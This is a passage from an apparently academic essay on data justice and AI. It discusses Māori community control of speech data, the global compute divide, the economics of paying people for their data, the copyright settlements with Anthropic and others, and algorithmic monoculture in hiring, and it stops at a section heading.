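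In 2016 the station began to interview speakers of Māori in their nineties and wanted to show a transcript beside each recording. Few people knew the language well enough to transcribe it, so the staff decided to train a speech recogniser, which learns from recordings paired with the correct text. Many learners could read Māori aloud better than they could write down what they heard, so the staff asked volunteers to read set sentences aloud. They offered $5,000 to the community group that sent in the most recordings. In ten days about 2,500 people made some 200,000 recordings, a total of 310 hours.

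With this material the team adapted an open-source model from Mozilla, then built a transcription service, a synthetic Māori voice and Rongo, an app that helps learners with pronunciation. Leoni, Steven and colleagues report in *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (2024) that the training data grew from about 400 to 5,000 hours and that the share of words the recogniser got wrong fell from 27 to 10 per cent on test sentences the team had compiled.

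They also describe a version the team held back. In the far north, native speakers often pronounce the "wh" in a word such as *whakarongo* (to listen) as "h", but they still write "wh". The new version handled changes of speaker better and made fewer errors overall, but it began to misspell these words and sometimes split them into nonsense. The team suspected that 930 hours of added English recordings had trained it to write "h" for every "h" sound. The language specialists would not accept the release until the engineers had corrected the balance of the training data, partly by adding about 90 hours of Māori speech from around the country. A company that hired the same specialists but judged its product by average errors might well have overruled them.

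Te Hiku describes itself as the guardian of the recordings, not their owner, and its Kaitiakitanga Licence is named after the Māori word for guardianship. The licence requires users to respect the people the data comes from and to return any benefit to them. Developers who want to use Te Hiku's software must sign a binding agreement not to use it for surveillance or tracking, to mine Māori data, or to build their own Māori datasets. Te Hiku rejects full open access because most Indigenous people lack the resources to profit from it, and writes in the licence that by simply publishing everything "we further allow ourselves to be colonised digitally". Jones, Mahelona, Duncan and colleagues (2025) defend this policy in *Kaitiaki*. The policy still allows sharing. A researcher in the Cook Islands used the Māori data as a base for work on a related language, and reached about 70 per cent accuracy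 with only tens of hours of new recordings.

Others have adopted the licence. Digital.govt.nz's *Sharing cultural content made with the Lab* describes a government lab that made it the default for cultural content, and Waatea News (2025) reported that the University of Auckland is helping to build a pronunciation tool under it. But a licence binds only those who accept it. OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recogniser that can transcribe Māori, in 2022 without signing any agreement with Te Hiku. New Zealand has no law on Māori data sovereignty, and its Privacy Act does not recognise collective rights, so Kukutai concludes that communities may be the best defence against misuse.

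The Te Hiku case supports the claim that local control can produce useful tools and better decisions about them. It is weaker evidence about income, because Te Hiku's accounts describe tools, training and jobs, not payments to the people who made the recordings. It also raises the question of which group should govern. Māori all over the country speak the language, and volunteers from many tribes may have contributed, but the station belongs to five tribes. Those who govern on behalf of a people may also come to serve only a few of its members.

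### Data colonialism and community governance

Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias, who developed the idea of data colonialism in *The Costs of Connection* (2019), argue that companies treat everyday life as raw material that is free to take, as colonisers once treated land. They compare the terms of service that users click through with the *Requerimiento*, a declaration that Spanish conquerors read in Spanish to people who could not understand it. *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI’s grab for Indigenous knowledge* (Hill, 2026) reports that the technologist Amber Craig makes a similar comparison with the Doctrine of Discovery, under which European powers claimed lands where other peoples already lived.

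Data extraction most resembles colonialism in how the taking happens. The taker decides that nobody owns something and then writes the rules for using it. The consequences are less alike, because colonisers killed people and deprived them of their land, whereas a company that copies a recording leaves the original in place. Couldry and Mejias accept that the violence is different. They also apply the term "data colonialism" to everyone who uses digital platforms, including people in rich countries. This makes the term less useful for this argument, since a remedy that returns authority to a particular people cannot help if everybody has been colonised.

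The comparison fits best where a company takes data from people who have already been dispossessed. When companies began acquiring Māori speech for language courses that they could sell to Māori, Keoni Mahelona, Te Hiku's chief technology officer, said, "It's just like taking our land and selling it back to us."

African researchers have drawn a less separatist conclusion from similar complaints. Research ICT Africa's *African algorithmic governance* argues that most principles for governing algorithms come from the Global North and neglect conditions common in Africa, such as distrust of government after colonial rule, missing official data and low incomes. It attributes the exclusion of Black South African women from loans to inaccurate historical data. It proposes building on African traditions in which communities set their priorities together. For example, assessments of an agricultural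 system's effects could centre on the experiences of the farmers who use it, and communities could help design the tools meant for them.

These proposals rest on an argument about values and do not yet have results from places that have tried them. They also offer communities less control than CARE does. Farmers who help design a system have some influence on it, but unless they can also refuse it, whoever commissioned it still makes the final decision. The phrase "African values of collectivism" covers more than fifty countries with very different political traditions, so the approach depends on local institutions that each community would have to identify for itself.

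### Countries with and without compute

National governments now make a similar claim. They want data about their citizens, and the machines that process it, to be subject to their own laws. An important difference is that Indigenous peoples often assert their authority against the state they live in. A government that won full control over data in its territory would also control data about the minorities there.

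Still, the worry about outsiders is similar. OpenAI's GPT-4 described ownership of the Dokdo islands, which Japan also claims, as disputed, contrary to the South Korean government's position. Yew and colleagues cite this as one reason South Koreans wanted their own language models. The episode also suggests that a government may want a national model to promote its own version of the truth, a motive other people may like less.

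In *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024), Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins recorded which AI chips six leading cloud companies, three American and three Chinese, offered in each country in October 2023, and sorted the countries into three classes.

| Class | Chips on offer | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Compute North | Advanced enough to train large models | 17, including the United States, China, Japan, India and the United Kingdom |
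| Compute South | Older chips, better suited to running models | 13, including Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa and Switzerland |
| Compute Desert | None | All others, including every African country except South Africa |

China and the United States together had 49 of the 101 locations with such chips. Only the United States and the Netherlands had the most powerful one, Nvidia's H100. A government in the Compute North could require an audit before anyone trained a model on its territory. A government in the Compute South could at least control which models companies ran there, and a government in the Compute Desert could do neither.

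The map records types of chip but not their numbers, and it leaves out private data centres, Google's own chips and state supercomputers. Finland counts as part of the Compute Desert although it hosts LUMI, a European public supercomputer with nearly 12,000 AI chips. Governments and companies have also built a great deal since 2023. By June 2026 Nvidia had led or supported the creation of what it calls "AI factories" in 25 countries, according to Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026) in *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*.

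### Why local machines need not mean local control

Hosting more data centres does not necessarily give a government more authority over computing. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, examined 775 data-centre projects outside the United States and found that American companies operated 48 per cent of them by investment value. The researchers use investment as a rough stand-in for computing capacity and call the figure an initial estimate. The American government could therefore regulate a large amount of computing abroad by giving orders to the companies that run it.

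A health ministry could store the ten hospitals' records in its own capital and still lack control over decisions that affect the system. If an American company ran the data centre, American investigators could obtain a warrant for the records under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, which covers data that American companies hold in any country. The US government could also order the company to suspend its service. Even if the ministry owned the building and employed the staff, it would need replacement chips, which American export controls can delay, as they did when Kazakhstan was building its first supercomputer. And if the disease-detection model were proprietary, its developer could change or withdraw it.

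Encryption solves part of the problem. Microsoft lets some customers keep the keys outside its cloud, so it cannot read their data, but it can still switch off the service.

Vendors now sell products in response to these worries. At a Paris conference in 2023, Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, urged all countries and regions to develop their own sovereign AI. Nvidia now reportedly makes about $30 billion, or 14 per cent of its revenue, from such sales. Meinhardt and colleagues describe several kinds of offer. Microsoft, Google and Amazon run clouds with extra controls that keep data in the country. Some European firms run their own clouds on American technology, as Thales does in France with Google's. Armies and intelligence agencies buy systems that are not connected to the vendor's worldwide network. OpenAI offers governments local versions of its models, which they can adapt but cannot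 inspect or retrain.

The French arrangement gives stronger legal protection than the other commercial clouds because a French company holds the administrative access. Microsoft and Amazon have promised to challenge in court any order to suspend their European services, which implies that they think such an order is possible. Meinhardt and colleagues conclude that these products often change the form of dependence without ending it. A country that builds everything around Nvidia's chips would have to rewrite much of its software to stop using them. In 2026, OpenAI shelved a large data-centre project in the United Kingdom on which British plans for sovereign AI had partly relied.

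Yew and colleagues compare these deals with the oil concessions of the twentieth century, which gave American and British companies exclusive rights to land in the Middle East. The governments there remained sovereign in law, but foreign companies controlled production. Yew and colleagues acknowledge that the analogy is imperfect, because oil companies came to buy a resource and AI companies say they are bringing one. But AI companies may take something too, as when Iceland gave OpenAI high-quality data on its language in return for access.

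These purchases have allowed many governments to keep public records in the country and given some local developers their first access to advanced chips. Almost no country can be completely self-sufficient, so it is more useful to measure how easily a government could change supplier. Open models such as Apertus make changing easier because a country keeps its own copies.

### When self-governing regions are unequal

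A region with complete authority over its own affairs may still have few resources to govern with. Iris Marion Young, whose account of oppression informs much work on data justice, made this objection to local autonomy in *Justice and the Politics of Difference* (1990). She had in mind American suburbs, where well-off towns use planning rules to keep out poorer people and spend their taxes on themselves. She argued that if every locality has the final say over its own resources, those that start with more will keep it, and they can also make decisions that harm their neighbours.

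The French economist Rémy Prud'homme made a similar argument about public finance in *The Dangers of Decentralization* (1995). A national budget reduces regional inequality almost automatically, because richer regions pay more tax while the government spends roughly similar amounts per person everywhere. If each region taxes and spends for itself, this transfer disappears. A region that tries to redistribute alone may also drive away its rich taxpayers and attract poor newcomers.

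In an invented example, two regions with equal populations earn 90 and 10 a head. If they pool half their income, the first contributes 45 and the second 5. Dividing the 50 equally gives each region 25, so the first ends up with 70 a head and the second with 30.

| Arrangement | Richer region | Poorer region |
|---|---|---|
| Full autonomy | 90 | 10 |
| Pooling half of income | 70 | 30 |

Without pooling, the poorer region would have to triple its earnings to do as well. To spend 9 a head on schools and clinics, it would need a 90 per cent tax, whereas the richer region would need only 10 per cent. Pooling might weaken the richer region's incentive to produce, but the effect would have to be severe to leave the poorer region worse off. If the richer region's earnings fell from 90 to 60, the poorer region would still end up with 22.5.

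The same inequality affects data. If each region governed its own hospital records, the richer one could use them to train a model, while the poorer one might have only the right to refuse. Indigenous peoples also differ in what they can do with their data. Māori were numerous enough to collect hundreds of hours of speech in ten days. The Makah of the Pacific north-west coast have only around a dozen speakers of their language, and standard methods may not work on its long compound words.

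Prud'homme's argument is strongest against autonomy without any revenue sharing, which few countries have. Canada's provinces have wide powers, and its constitution commits the federal government to payments that let poorer provinces offer comparable services at comparable tax rates. Local decision-making can therefore coexist with revenue sharing, as long as the richer provinces remain willing to pay or cannot opt out.

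Young proposed a different division of powers. Regional governments covering cities and suburbs together would plan investment and services, and neighbourhood assemblies would send representatives to them. People would have a real voice in decisions that affect them, but localities would not each have a veto. A group would keep sole authority only over matters that neither harm others nor set the terms on which others must live. By this test, Te Hiku could decide alone who may use its elders' recordings, but a rich region could not do the same to keep all the tax from data centres that serve the whole country.

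Defenders of Indigenous self-government can reply that Young's objection is aimed at the region with 90, whereas most Indigenous peoples are in the position of the region with 10, often because others took what they had. Returning authority to them remedies a past wrong rather than protecting a privilege. Self-government also does not require them to give up transfers. Mahelona (2022) notes in *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages* that a Treaty claim to 4G radio spectrum paid for Te Hiku's speech research, so the station's independence rested partly on a share of a national resource. Young later argued that self-determination for Indigenous peoples should mean freedom from domination, not from all outside obligations.

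The philosopher Jeremy Waldron argued in *Superseding Historic Injustice* (1992) that changed circumstances can weaken claims based on past dispossession, because land taken unjustly long ago may now be home to people who have done no wrong and need it. This objection is serious for the return of land but weaker for data, as a people can regain authority over its recordings without making anyone homeless. The harm is also recent enough for living people to feel it, since many Māori grew up without the language their grandparents spoke.

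Formerly colonised countries can make a version of the reply from dispossession, but a wealthy state that was never colonised cannot use it to justify keeping its income from compute. The reply also leaves a hard choice for any people whose government offers them a share of pooled income only in return for their data. On the strongest version of the argument, the people are entitled to refuse and live on 10 instead of 30. Their poorest members, including children who had no vote, would bear most of the loss.

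## Does spreading data ownership spread the money?

A people that refused pooled income and kept its data might hope to earn something by selling access to it. Under proposals to treat data as personal property or as labour, everybody else could also hope to be paid for theirs. The main difficulty is that a buyer can usually get one person's data for far less than that person's share of the profits.

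### Average and marginal value

Suppose a company makes $20 billion a year from the data of 2 billion users, an average of $10 each. People who say that users should get their share often have a figure like this in mind. But a manager deciding whether to pay one particular user will consider how much profit the company would lose without her, which economists call her marginal value. The company can learn nearly everything it needs from the other 1,999,999,999 users, so her marginal value is close to zero.

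If it were a tenth of a cent for every user, paying each of them that amount would cost $2 million, and the company would keep the other $19.998 billion. The loss per person is larger when many people withdraw together, because the company then has fewer similar users to learn from. These invented figures show the pattern:

| Users who withdraw together | Profit the company loses | Loss per person who withdraws |
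|---|---|---|
| 1 | A tenth of a cent | A tenth of a cent |
| 20 million | $2 million | 10 cents |
| 1 billion | $2 billion | $2 |
| 2 billion | $20 billion | $10 |

The last column also shows the most that each member of a group could win by bargaining, since the company would rather lose the data than pay more than it is worth. Even a worldwide union that took the entire profit would get only $10 per member. That is more than three days' income for someone living on $3 a day, but most people in rich countries would hardly notice it.

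The difference between the value of one book and the value of many also came up in court, when a group of writers sued Meta for training its models on their books. An expert witness for the company said that a single book changed a model's scores on standard tests by less than 0.06 per cent, which was "no different from noise". According to the Authors Guild, an organisation of American writers, the judge nevertheless wrote that books "make for especially valuable training data". Both statements can be true, because one book may make no measurable difference while hundreds of thousands of books make a large one. Vincent (2025) argues in *One book is worth "0.06%" benchmark points to AI* that no technical method can settle whether to value a single book, a publisher's list or all books together. In practice, the right group to value depends on how well authors can organise.

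Text can also be priced by the work of writing it. Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, calculated what it would cost to pay people to write the training text of 64 language models from scratch. They assumed a writing speed of 30 words a minute and a wage of $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage of 167 countries. At that rate, a 70,000-word novel costs about $150. Even so, the text would have cost at least ten times as much as training the model, and about 300 times as much for GPT-4. Three of the ten companies they examined would have owed more than a year's revenue. This is evidence of how much unpaid work the models depend on, but it does not predict a market price, because a company that can copy existing text for free has no reason to pay someone to write it again.

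### How one person's data lowers the price of another's

Data also sells cheaply because people resemble one another. Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022) explain this in *Too Much Data* with a model in which a platform buys data from people whose characteristics are related. Each sale reveals something about people who did not take part in it, an effect on outsiders that economists call an externality. Viljoen's horizontal relations therefore affect prices as well as rights.

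In a hypothetical example, a company would gain $100 from knowing everything relevant about either of two people, Dina and Ewan. Dina would give up that much privacy for $50, but Ewan would want $300. If their habits are unrelated, the company buys Dina's data for $50 but not Ewan's, because his price is higher than his data is worth to the company.

Now suppose their habits have a correlation of 0.99, where 1 would let the company work out one person's habits exactly from the other's. In a simple version of the model, the company can learn about 98 per cent (the square of the correlation) of what there is to know about one of them from the other's data. Once Dina has sold, Ewan can protect only the remaining 2 per cent by refusing. That protection is worth about $6 to him, so he will sell for that amount. Once Ewan has sold, Dina will likewise accept about $1.

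| | Unrelated habits | Correlation of 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Dina receives | $50 | $1 |
| Ewan receives | Nothing, and keeps his privacy | $6 |
| Company's gain after paying | $50 | $193 |
| Dina's gain or loss, counting privacy | 0 | −$49 |
| Ewan's gain or loss, counting privacy | 0 | −$294 |
| Total | $50 | −$150 |

Dina and Ewan would both be better off if neither sold. This result assumes that each expects the other to sell, but even if they did not expect this, the company could get Ewan's data cheaply by paying Dina her full $50 first and then offering Ewan $6.

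A low price therefore does not show that people care little about privacy. Acemoglu and colleagues also find that competition between platforms does not solve the problem and may make people worse off, so breaking up a dominant company would not necessarily raise the price. They suggest that an intermediary could remove what each person's data reveals about others before passing the data on. Ewan's refusal would then protect him again, and he could hold out for his real price.

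In *The Economics of Social Data*, Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan (2020) model an intermediary that buys data from consumers and sells it to a producer, who uses it to set prices. The intermediary has to compensate each consumer only for the harm her own disclosure causes her, not for what other people's data has already revealed. Each person adds less new information as more people join, and when the number of consumers is very large, the intermediary keeps the whole value of the information. When consumers are broadly similar, it also prefers to sell anonymous data about the market as a whole. Consumers can therefore have good privacy protection and still receive almost no payment.

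These are theoretical results, and they apply best to ordinary consumer data. A patient with a rare disease, or an author with an unusual subject, has fewer substitutes and could expect a better price. Sharing data can also benefit other people, as when drivers' locations reveal a traffic jam. But the models suggest that most people would earn very little from a right to sell their data.

### The payment rule decides who gains

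A government could ignore market prices, tax technology companies and pay the proceeds to the people whose data the companies used. In 2019 the governor of California proposed a "data dividend" of this kind. Vincent, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Mapping the Potential and Pitfalls of "Data Dividends"*, simulated how such payments might be distributed. They trained simple models on ten public datasets, for tasks such as predicting incomes, detecting heart disease and distinguishing favourable from unfavourable reviews. They estimated each record's influence, meaning how much worse the model would perform without it. Some records have negative influence because the model performs better without them.

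To turn influence into money, a government has to decide how to treat negative influence scores. Vincent and colleagues compared four simple rules. The table applies them to an invented case in which four people each contribute one record and share $100.

| Rule | Ada (influence −96) | Bo (1) | Cy (2) | Di (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift: add the same amount to every score so that the lowest is zero, then pay in proportion | $0 | $32.80 | $33.10 | $34.10 |
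| Clipping: treat negative scores as zero, then pay in proportion | $0 | $12.50 | $25 | $62.50 |
| Absolute value: ignore the minus signs, then apply the shift rule | $95 | $0 | $1 | $4 |
| Binning: pay the top half twice as much as the bottom half | $16.70 | $16.70 | $33.30 | $33.30 |

The absolute-value rule makes some sense, because developers may have reason to reward a harmful record if it reveals an error in their model.

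In simulations by Vincent and colleagues, the absolute-value and clipping rules made some payments extremely unequal. Some results had a Gini index around 80, on a scale from 0, when everyone gets the same, to 100, when one person gets everything. The index for incomes in the United States is 39.1. When they applied the absolute-value rule to the income dataset, the median payment to men was 2.5 times the median payment to women. Under the shift rule, the median payments to different groups were equal on average.

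A few people had written a large share of the Amazon and Yelp reviews, so even a flat payment per review produced high inequality. When the researchers instead added up the influence of each person's reviews and applied the shift rule to the totals, the index never rose above 1.6. But payments that equal are nearly the same as giving everyone an identical sum, which a government could do from general taxation without measuring anyone's influence.

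The simulation is good evidence that the technical choice of payment rule can decide who gains. It is much weaker evidence of what payments today's models would produce. The influence estimates had an average correlation of 0.93 with the results of retraining the simplest type of model, but only 0.24 for a small neural network, and a large language model is a neural network trained on trillions of words. The simulation also did not cover the whole economy. An unequal dividend could still reduce overall inequality if the few people who received large payments were poor.

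Newer methods have not removed these difficulties. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that measuring the causal effect of data on a model's behaviour still takes too much computation for large language models. Some methods would require developers to retrain the model many times, leaving out different data each time. *Do Data Valuations Make Good Data Prices?* (2025) reports that paying sellers by measured contribution would give them an incentive to misstate their costs.

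Buyers can also manipulate the measurements that determine payment. In *FU-AUTHOR*, Keating, Torp and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on twenty books, fifteen whose authors had to be paid and five that were free to use. An independent auditor would pay for the passages that appeared to have most influenced each piece of the model's output. The common methods for finding those passages give low scores to text that a model has learned thoroughly, so the researchers trained the model further on the fifteen books and made it partly forget the free ones. The authors' share of each dollar fell by 62.5 per cent under one method, from 72 cents to about 27 cents, and by 16.7 per cent under another.

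This manipulation made the model worse at predicting unseen passages from the authors' books, with accuracy falling from 68 to 48 per cent, although another AI system could match the model's writing to the right book more easily than before. The test covered only twenty books, so it does not establish how well the manipulation would work on a commercial model. Even so, it shows that a neutral auditor and honest records are not enough to guarantee fair payment, because both steps of the manipulation are ordinary training techniques that a company could justify on other grounds.

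### What authors, publishers and annotators have received

The largest payment to writers so far came from a lawsuit rather than a market. In June 2025 a federal judge, William Alsup, ruled that training Anthropic's models on books was fair use, which American copyright law allows without permission. But he also found that Anthropic had infringed copyright by keeping more than 7 million pirated copies in a central library. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case, and another judge gave final approval in July 2026. According to The Korea Times' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026), she awarded the lawyers just over $101 million of the $187.5 million they had requested.

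The Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* reports that rights holders claimed 440,490 of the 482,460 eligible works. Every title receives the same amount, so nobody had to measure each one's influence on a model. The first instalment was $2,203.56 per title, about 70 per cent of the total. The Anthropic Copyright Settlement website gave the week of 23 November 2026 as the expected start of payments. By default, an author and a trade publisher split the money equally, so the author gets about $1,100 from the first instalment.

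Anthropic had reportedly downloaded about 7 million copies, but only about 500,000 titles qualified after duplicates and ineligible works were removed. To be eligible, a book needed a standard identifying number and timely registration with the US Copyright Office. Some authors lost their payment because their publishers had failed to register the copyright. One publisher, Macmillan, offered to compensate its authors for this. Writers published only outside the United States were probably more likely to miss out, since their publishers had less reason to register there. On Alsup's reasoning, a company that had bought the books lawfully would have owed their authors nothing for training on them.

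Licensing deals pay for permission in advance. Rob Kelly, who had logged 99 such deals by September 2026, told The Media Copilot that training rights are becoming less common in them and that publishers increasingly sell the use of their articles in chatbots' answers (*What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing*, 2026). *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* (Davies, 2026) reports that the publisher of *Vogue* and *The New Yorker* signed a multi-year agreement in November.

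Publishers and AI buyers rarely disclose their prices. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Amazon would pay the New York Times $20 million to $25 million a year, close to 1 per cent of the newspaper's revenue. Smaller sellers have less influence over what they get. Pachal (2026) writes in *Publishers finally have AI buyers but no say in the price* that buyers set the terms, and that very little of an estimated $1 billion business in reselling scraped content reaches the newsrooms that produced it.

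People who write on companies' websites are usually not paid for it. In 2024 Reuters reported that Google would pay the discussion site Reddit about $60 million a year for access to its users' posts. Reddit had about 73 million daily users, so an equal split would have given each of them roughly 82 cents a year. A cooperative that owned the posts and had no costs could not have paid these users more than that, on average, from Google's payment.

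Annotators, who label data and rate models' answers, are paid for their time. Kandpal and Raffel cite hourly rates from about $1 to $50 in 2023, depending on the work. Time magazine reported that year that Kenyan workers who labelled violent and sexual text for OpenAI took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour, while OpenAI's contract with their employer, Sama, set a rate of $12.50 an hour. Sama said this rate also covered its other costs, including managers' pay. At $2 an hour, a worker would need about 550 hours, or nearly fourteen weeks of full-time work, to earn what an author received from the settlement's first instalment for half the rights in one book.

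*Fairshare Data Pricing via Data Valuation for Large Language Models* (2025) argues that annotators' pay does not reflect the value of their work, and proposes prices based on how much the data improves a model. Such prices might help specialists whose labels are scarce. They would do less for workers whose labels many others could supply, because each of these workers, like each of the company's 2 billion users, adds little value that others could not.

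This is a poor record by the difference principle, because the best-documented low pay went to some of the poorest contributors and the large payments went to holders of registered copyrights. Supporters of a data-owning democracy can fairly answer that they want to give everyone rights that only a few people now hold. But extending those rights to the Kenyan workers and the Reddit users would not by itself raise the price of what each of them has to sell.

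### Bargaining together

The best reply to these findings is that people could sell their data together. Suppose that Dina and Ewan each value their privacy at $50 and have the same correlation of 0.99. Separately, each would sell for about $1. If they agree to sell together or not at all, the company has to offer at least $100 for the pair, and it could pay up to $200 without losing money. The price rises because the company can no longer use one person's sale to lower the price it offers the other.

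The agreement has to bind them, because otherwise the company could offer Dina $60 to sell alone and learn almost everything about Ewan without paying him. In a larger group, the company would have many more members to tempt.

Authors have already lost a licensing opportunity because they had no such group. FisherBroyles' *Summary and Strategic Analysis of Judge Chhabria's Fair Use Ruling* quotes the finding in the Meta case that the company's head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million on licences. Meta then discovered that individual authors, not publishers, generally held the rights to license books for training, and that no organisation could license them collectively. Across half a million titles, $100 million would have been $200 each, about a sixteenth of what the Anthropic settlement should eventually pay per title. This suggests that the threat of piracy damages was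 worth more to authors than voluntary licensing, though an organised group might have negotiated a higher sum.

Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, propose organisations that would represent large groups of writers, researchers or ordinary users. These organisations could negotiate over payment, what companies may do with the data and what companies must report. Competition law generally forbids independent sellers to fix prices together, so Vincent, Prewitt and Li want regulators to state which kinds of joint bargaining are lawful. They also want producers to close off ways for AI companies to get the same material without negotiating.

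News publishers have begun to organise. In October 2026 the New York Times, the news agency AFP and The Economist were among more than 40 new members of SPUR, a coalition seeking common standards for licensing deals (Tobitt, 2026, *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR*). Its members own content that buyers want and can afford lawyers to protect it. Reddit users have neither advantage, and a company that disliked their terms could use other text. Kandpal and Raffel note that collections of public-domain and openly licensed writing already contain hundreds of billions to trillions of words.

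A group may also want authority more than income. The Writers Guild of America, the screenwriters' union, struck for 148 days in 2023 and won limits on how studios use AI. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) reports that under the agreement, studios may not use AI-generated text to reduce a writer's credit or pay, and may not require writers to use AI. The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, negotiated rules on consent and payment for digital replicas of its members. In Spain, employers must tell workers' representatives about the rules behind algorithms that affect working conditions. None of these rules depends on the value of one person's data.

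People still need to act as a group to have authority over data, because a company can train nearly the same model without any one person's records. A tribe that controls most recordings of its dialect, or a union that can stop production, can refuse effectively. The screenwriters' agreement protected their jobs and credits, but according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026), it did not settle whether studios may train models on the writers' existing scripts.

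## One algorithm or many: who is wrongly refused?

Few people belong to a group that can bargain over the data behind an algorithm, but many will apply to an employer, a lender or a welfare office that uses one, and some will be wrongly refused. If several systems make such decisions, someone wrongly refused by one can try another. This is a reason to prefer many systems to one only if the systems make different mistakes.

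### Ten employers and a thousand applicants

Suppose that 1,000 qualified people apply to all ten employers in a town, and each employer wrongly rejects 200 of them at the screening stage. If the employers share one algorithm, they all reject the same 200 people, who get no interview anywhere. If each has its own system and the errors are independent, an applicant's chance of ten rejections is 0.2 to the tenth power, or about one in ten million. The employers make 2,000 wrongful rejections in both cases. An auditor who checked them one at a time would find an error rate of 20 per cent at each and could not tell whether they shared an algorithm.

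Researchers call the first situation algorithmic monoculture, after the practice of planting a single crop, which one disease can destroy. The term also covers separate algorithms that make the same mistakes. Suppose each of the ten systems wrongly rejects 60 per cent of the qualified members of one group, and their errors are independent within that group. All ten systems will then reject about 6 in 1,000 of these qualified members. The table shows how many people per 1,000 are rejected by every employer, for different numbers of applications.

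| Applications | 20% error, one algorithm | 20% error, separate systems | 60% error, one algorithm | 60% error, separate systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 | 600 | 600 |
| 3 | 200 | 8 | 600 | 216 |
| 5 | 200 | 0.3 | 600 | 78 |
| 10 | 200 | 0.0001 | 600 | 6 |

Separate systems reduce the harm from a shared bias, but mainly for people who can apply widely. A member of the disadvantaged group who has time for only three applications still has a 22 per cent chance of being rejected for all three. Even those who apply to all ten employers can expect only four interviews, while other applicants who do the same can expect eight.

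Errors can also coincide without any bias against a recognised group. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 applicants have unusual careers, and each system rejects 90 per cent of them and about 12 per cent of the others. The average error rate is still 20 per cent, but all ten systems will reject about 35 of the 100 and almost none of the other 900.

### When exclusion wrongs someone

The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman argue that an arbitrary decision does not in itself wrong anyone. An employer who interviews only people with purple shoelaces is foolish, but she does not owe it to applicants to pursue her own interests efficiently. They therefore have no complaint unless she promised to use other criteria or the rule hides something like racial prejudice.

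They think this changes when one criterion governs most of the jobs or loans in a market. Many moral theories count exclusion from a whole area of life as a serious harm that needs a justification. An arbitrary rule has none, while a rule that helps employers find good workers has some, but perhaps not enough if the exclusion is severe. The victims need not belong to a disadvantaged group, since an algorithm could have equal error rates for every race and sex and still reject the same individuals everywhere. Employer after employer rejected Kyle Behm, an American who eventually learned that they all used the same hiring algorithm, which seemed to have marked him down because of a mental health condition.

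Creel and Hellman's remedy is to vary the decisions. Several models are often about equally accurate overall but wrong about different people. Suppose a vendor has five such models, each of which wrongly rejects a different 200 of the 1,000 applicants. If the vendor picks one at random for each application, a person's chance of ten rejections falls back to one in ten million. The vendor could still own all the models, hold all the data and collect all the fees, so control would be as centralised as before. Ten rival vendors that trained their models on the same records might spread control and profits more widely but might still reject the same people.

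Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that monoculture excludes more people, because they measure exclusion by jobs rather than interviews. If a town has 800 vacancies for 1,000 applicants, 200 people will be left without work whatever software the employers use. When employers share a ranking, the second can still hire people the first passed over, because it chooses from those who remain. With three candidates, two firms with one job each, and random rankings, each candidate has a one-in-three chance of ending up without a job, whether or not the firms share a ranking.

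They reach no general conclusion about whether a shared algorithm or a mixture is worse for groups. If every available algorithm put some group at the very bottom, a shared algorithm would certainly shut out a whole group, while a mixture might not. If none did, a shared algorithm could not shut out a whole group, but a mixture still could by chance. They also doubt that an interview does much good for someone who does not get the job.

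This objection is persuasive where the number of opportunities is fixed, but much weaker for welfare benefits, diagnoses and many loans. When a second doctor detects a cancer that the first missed, no other patient loses a diagnosis. Hedden and Raghavan accept that if firms hired everyone above a fixed score, more people would get jobs under varied algorithms, because there would be more jobs. Where the number is not fixed, the first table is a fair guide to who goes without.

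### Why a better algorithm can produce worse hires

Monoculture may also harm employers. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) model two firms that take turns, in random order, to hire one person each from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or buy a ranking from a vendor. The vendor's ranking is more accurate than either firm's own, but if both firms buy it, they get the same one.

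If both buy it, the firm that hires second has to take the ranking's second choice. If the firms judge independently, the second firm can often hire its own first choice, which under plausible conditions is the better bet. A hiring committee with two posts to fill faces the same choice. It could appoint its top two candidates today, or appoint one and meet again tomorrow to rank the rest afresh, and in the model the second meeting pays off. These invented figures for the expected value of each firm's hire illustrate the result:

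| | Firm 2 judges for itself | Firm 2 buys the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 judges for itself | 10 each | Firm 1 gets 8, Firm 2 gets 11 |
| Firm 1 buys the ranking | Firm 1 gets 11, Firm 2 gets 8 | 9 each |

Each firm gains by buying the ranking, whatever its rival does. Both therefore buy it and get 9, although they would have got 10 by judging for themselves. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, however accurate the firms' own judgement is, there is a more accurate algorithm that would leave them worse off in this way.

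Hedden and Raghavan cite a later proof that this loss is limited, with the best possible total at most twice what firms achieve when they are free to choose, and usually much closer to it. They also simulated a single system that averages many independent assessments of each candidate. It chose slightly better candidates than firms using those assessments separately, and both did better than an ordinary shared algorithm. But it might be too expensive, because someone would have to produce all the separate assessments. They worry most that firms sharing an algorithm will learn less. If it underrates a new kind of candidate, nobody hires such a person and discovers the mistake. In their simulations, groups that learned separately were more likely between them to identify the better option.

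### Measuring shared failure

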